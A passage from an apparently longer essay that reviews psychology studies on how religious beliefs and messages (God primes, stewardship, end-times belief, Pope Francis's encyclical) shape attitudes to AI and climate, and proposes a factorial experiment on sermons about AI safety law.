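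The main result has not held up well. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) repeated the five online experiments and found no effect they could distinguish from zero. *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of them. Even at 0.03, if we paired a random person who had thought about God with a random person who hadn't, the first would be more open to AI's advice in only about 52 of 100 pairs. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, which must include the one at the dentist's, and they don't know why the effect disappeared.

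Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest in *Reply to Moore et al* that the size of the effect could depend on whether participants followed the instructions and what they already thought of AI. Both are plausible. For example, participants who write only three words about God to collect a fee have hardly thought about God. But limiting the analysis to people who followed the instructions would lose the benefit of random assignment, because people who willingly write a paragraph about God differ from people who don't.

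Two Japanese studies, with 168 and 120 participants, support only the first step of the explanation. *How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences* reports that people who wrote about God felt smaller than people who wrote about their daily activities, but they didn't think humans any more imperfect, and their preferences about AI didn't change. The studies were small, and with 60 people in each of two groups, researchers have a good chance of detecting only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Short reminders of God have also failed to produce expected effects in other research. Nine studies had suggested that such reminders encourage risk-taking, but *Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* reports that an attempt to repeat two of them, with 1,104 people, reproduced neither result.

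MacKay wanted Christians to remember how little they can foresee. If the effect were real, a congregation that took this to heart might rely more on chatbots, which would be awkward for preachers of stewardship. The replications make this less of a concern. The experiments also measured whose advice people would take about a film or an investment fund, so they are weak evidence of whether people fear losing control of AI or want laws against it.

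Surveys still find some openness to AI among religious people. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) surveyed 695 people and found that the more religious were more open to moral advice from chatbots. This finding is correlational, so it has the same weaknesses as the other surveys of believers.

### Stewardship messages to Christians about the climate

Psychologists have tested stewardship in climate research, using language similar to MacKay's. Shin and Preston (2021), in *Green as the gospel*, compared it with dominion, the belief that God gave people the Earth to use as they like. The University of Illinois News Bureau's *Study* reports that they first surveyed 292 people. Those who believed in stewardship were more concerned about climate change, and those who believed in dominion were less concerned.

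They then ran an experiment with 588 Christians from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Pacific Standard's *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change* describes the three articles used in the experiment. One said that Thomas Aquinas and other Christians believed humans should protect the earth. Another said that God wants people to benefit from the Earth's resources and "use it for their needs". Both cited the Bible. The third, for the control group, was about the popularity of baby names.

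Compared with the control group, readers of the stewardship article believed more strongly in human-caused climate change, saw it more as a moral issue, and said they were more willing to change their own behaviour. The shifts were fairly small. The dominion article produced no matching shift in the other direction, which Preston called "a very hopeful result". The lack of a shift may also mean that one short article was too weak to change how readers saw ideas they had heard many times before.

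The stewardship article differed from the control article in more than religion, because it also told people to protect the earth. The experiment therefore can't show that the religious content caused the effect. A secular article with the same advice might have had as large an effect on Christians, but Shin and Preston didn't include one in this experiment.

*A Social Identity Approach to Engaging Christians in the Issue of Climate Change* (Goldberg, Gustafson and colleagues, 2019) reports two national surveys with 2,544 respondents, in which Christians gave "protecting God's creation" as a top reason for wanting to reduce global warming. The researchers then tested a stewardship message on Christians in two experiments with 1,620 people in total. In both, the message strengthened people's beliefs about the environment and climate change. The second experiment was a preregistered repeat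 of the first, which makes the finding more secure than most.

Goldberg and colleagues attribute the change partly to people seeing environmental protection as a moral and religious matter, and partly to their thinking that other Christians cared about it. The second explanation is more social than theological, since a churchgoer may not have disputed the science but assumed that people like her weren't interested. Statistical explanations like these are less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomly assigned the message but not the beliefs through which it supposedly worked.

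Stewardship messages have changed beliefs and concern, and in Shin and Preston's experiment they also changed intentions, but none of these results shows a change in behaviour. In a much larger test on 13,000 Americans, which ScienceUpFirst summarises, persuasive climate messages changed beliefs but not donations to environmental causes.

Religious language can also backfire. In one experiment on saving water, a Christian message made people, including Christians, less likely to agree with a proposed limit on water use. A religious argument for caring for creation may not help persuade people to accept a rule about their water use at home.

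### God in control or humans in control

*Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern*, published on Springer Nature Communities, describes an experiment with more than 3,300 American adults. It is closer to the AI debate because it varied who was said to control the future. One group read an invented article saying that religious scholars agreed God, not humanity, controls the Earth's future. Another group read a nearly identical article saying that humanity, not God, is in control, and a control group read nothing.

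People who read that God was in control were less likely than people who read that humans were in control to call climate change a major problem, to want policies to address it, or to request information about the climate from a government agency. Requesting information is a modest action, but it is one of the few that people took in this research. The article about human control had the larger effect, which means much of the gap came from its readers becoming more concerned.

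CARE's advice to preachers, that AI won't end the world because Christ reigns, resembles the article about God's control. If the result also holds for sermons, a sermon with this message might make a congregation less interested in AI laws.

MacKay would have rejected both articles, since he thought God's control of history took nothing away from human responsibility. Millions of Christians believe something similar, but neither article expressed that view. The experiment tested only messages that treat God and humanity as rivals for control. A preacher who says both that God rules history and that people will answer for what they build might get a quite different response.

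### End-times belief and climate policy

The best-known evidence that religious belief weakens concern for the future comes from a survey. In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) found less support for climate policy among Americans who believed in the Second Coming, the return of Jesus to Earth. They argue that people who expect the world to end have less reason to make sacrifices now for later benefits.

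They estimated that the belief "reduces the probability of strongly agreeing" that the government should act by more than 12 percent. "Reduces" is too strong, because nobody assigned the belief at random. Nature World News (2013) reports that the figure was almost 20 percent before they controlled for party, ideology and distrust of the media. Conservative politics could explain the drop, and something they didn't measure could explain part of what remained.

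Their question was also a poor test of whether people expect the end soon. It asked whether Jesus would return "someday", and 56 percent said yes, but Christians who believe he will return may not expect it soon. Religion in Public's *The Political Implications of End Times Belief* (2020) compares this result with other polls. In 2012, 13 percent expected the world to end in their lifetime as Revelation predicts, and in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, 35 percent agreed that the end times were very likely beginning.

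Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* bases this criticism on 14 months of interviews and focus groups with conservative Christians. At a Pentecostal church where the pastor preached that the last days had begun, a woman said of polar bears that "of course I don't want them to die", but that their dying was part of the world ending as it should. People who believed in the Second Coming but didn't think it was near mostly talked about their duty to look after the world, and one said the Bible "didn't tell us to be stupid".

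The writer also objects to the policy statement that Barker and Bearce's respondents had to judge, which said that global warming required immediate government action to prevent, among other things, "catastrophic loss of life". Someone could disagree because she distrusted the government or disliked the word "catastrophic". In all nine focus groups, people thought scientists were predicting the end of the world, and they rejected this because they believed only the Bible could say how the world would end.

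This last point matters more for AI than the 12 percent figure does. Yudkowsky's warning predicts the end of humanity, so some Christians may reject it as a rival prophecy, whatever they think of the technology. They might listen to the same concern if it were presented as a warning about a dangerous product. This is a guess based on interviews about another subject, but an experiment could easily test it.

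### Pope Francis's encyclical

In June 2015 Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical that accepted the scientific consensus on climate change and called care for the environment a religious duty. Researchers quickly set out to measure its effects, so it is the best precedent for *Magnifica Humanitas*.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change* describes 1,381 telephone interviews a week before the encyclical was published and 1,374 two weeks after. People who had heard more about the encyclical weren't more concerned overall. Liberals who knew of it were more worried than other liberals, but conservatives who knew of it were less worried than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics, whose pope and political allies disagreed, thought him less credible on the climate.

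The researchers say the encyclical "backfired" with conservatives. It may have, but people who follow the news closely are more likely to hear about encyclicals and also tend to hold firmer political views. Some of the conservatives who had heard of this one were probably less worried than other conservatives before Francis published it.

In an experiment, Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and his colleagues showed some people a photograph of the pope. Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict* reports that briefly seeing the photograph made people more likely to regard climate change as a moral issue, and that the effect was particularly strong among Republicans. In Shin and Preston's third study, 498 people read about the pope's encyclical on climate change, his position on birth control, or something unrelated. The climate passage increased belief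 in climate change and moral concern about it, but this depended on liking the pope. The birth control passage helps to separate the effect of what the pope said about the climate from the effect of merely mentioning him.

The most encouraging result comes from a survey of the same Americans in March and October 2015. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, found that support for climate action rose more among Catholics who attended church weekly than among everyone else. These Catholics also became more likely to call global warming a religious issue, and the sceptics among them became less sure that it wasn't happening, but neither change was significant at the 5 percent level (p = 0.067 and 0.079).

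Schonfeld and Winter-Levy then found that support for action rose mainly with the change in factual belief. People who became surer that the world was warming also wanted more done about it, while coming to see the issue as religious was much less closely linked to support. This is a correlation between changes of mind, so it doesn't prove that facts persuade better than appeals to duty. It does suggest that a pope can be useful by vouching for facts as well as by giving moral guidance.

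Their study is also rare in finding an effect months later, but Francis had kept speaking about the environment, including on a visit to the United States that September. The October answers therefore reflect his whole campaign, and perhaps many sermons, as well as one document. In a review of this research, Landrum (2022) finds strong evidence that Americans responded differently according to their politics. Across the whole population, she finds only small and possibly temporary rises in concern and in the pope's credibility.

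### What carries over to AI

Christians had a vocabulary for talking about the climate before researchers tested it. "Creation" means the natural world, God made it, and Genesis tells people to keep it. AI has no such place in the story, because people at known companies made it. Stewardship messages about the climate are rarely ambiguous about what needs care, but when a preacher calls for stewardship of AI, listeners may wonder whether they should look after the machine or protect their neighbours from it.

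Listeners also have a different role in AI than in climate change. Shin and Preston could ask Christians whether they would change their own habits, because most people burn fuel. Very few people train AI models, so for everyone else, stewardship of AI mostly means holding those who do to account by voting, complaining or refusing to use a product. The climate experiments didn't present oil companies as the stewards, so they can't show whether praising responsible developers makes a law seem less necessary.

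Citing facts worked for Francis, who could tell Catholics that scientists agreed the world was warming. Leo has no comparable consensus to cite on AI, because experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of it. But he could truthfully report particular incidents, which persuaded Engagious's focus groups better than the names of executives did.

Politics may matter less for AI than for climate, at least for now. Americans had argued about the climate along party lines for years before Francis wrote about it, whereas Republicans and Democrats told Pew in 2025 that they were about equally concerned about AI. Pope Leo's statements on AI also drew similar levels of agreement from people who liked him and people who disliked him, but YouGov hadn't told them the statements were his. The climate studies suggest that naming him could change the answers.

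The result about control seems the most likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on the word "creation". Telling people that the future is in human hands made them more concerned about the climate and more willing to act. The message might work differently for AI, though, because "humans are in control" is roughly Andreessen's reason for *not* worrying about it. Human control of the climate means that people are causing the problem and could stop, but people could take human control of AI to mean that the machines will obey.

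### A design for a direct test

When a bishop gives a calm sermon asking for an AI law, listeners may respond to the calm tone, the Bible, the bishop or the law. Real messages usually combine these four elements, so a useful experiment would have to separate them. In *The Pope, Politics, and Climate Change*, Myrick and Evans Comfort separated two such elements in an experiment with 415 people, using news stories with or without the pope, about either climate change or poverty. Researchers can use the same method to separate all four.

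| Part of the message | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Apocalyptic: the world we know may be about to end | Stewardship: this work is in our care and we must answer for it |
| Religious content | God and the Bible | Future generations, with no religious language |
| Messenger | A pastor | An AI engineer |
| Proposed action | A law requiring independent safety tests | No particular action |

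Combining them gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 messages. All would contain the same account of one real incident, such as the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, and the same statement that people can still do something about it. Without that statement, the apocalyptic versions would differ from the others in fatalism as well as tone. A control group would read only the account of the incident. Researchers could later add versions of the stewardship message that mention a garden or a parent, to see whether the image makes any difference.

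The sixteen groups can be small because each comparison uses every reader. With 3,200 readers, 200 for each message, 1,600 would read a religious version and 1,600 a secular one. That is enough to detect a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation about four times in five. Testing whether religious language works better from a pastor than from an engineer would take about four times as many people, or 12,800, if that difference is equally small. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 over their three experiments, so a study of that size is ambitious but possible.

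Researchers should ask about religion, end-times belief, political party, and opinions of pastors and engineers at least a week before anyone reads a message. Asking about God just beforehand would remind the groups given secular messages of God too. Asking afterwards could be worse, because the messages themselves could change the answers. In an experiment with 1,400 people, Jackson and colleagues found that reading about advances in AI lowered religious conviction more than reading about other science did. Readers may also think less of a pastor because they dislike his message, as conservative Catholics seem to have done with Francis.

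Afterwards, the researchers would separately measure concern, trust in AI systems, trust in developers and support for the testing law. They would also give people a chance to act, for example by emailing their representative or donating part of their fee to a group that campaigns on AI. A month later, they would ask the same questions again.

If the secular stewardship message worked as well as the religious one, speakers could leave out the references to God when addressing a mixed audience. If the pastor persuaded only people who already trusted pastors, the choice of speaker would matter more than the choice of verse. If the stewardship message increased trust in AI companies and reduced support for the testing law, a bishop who supports the law would do better to preach a different message.
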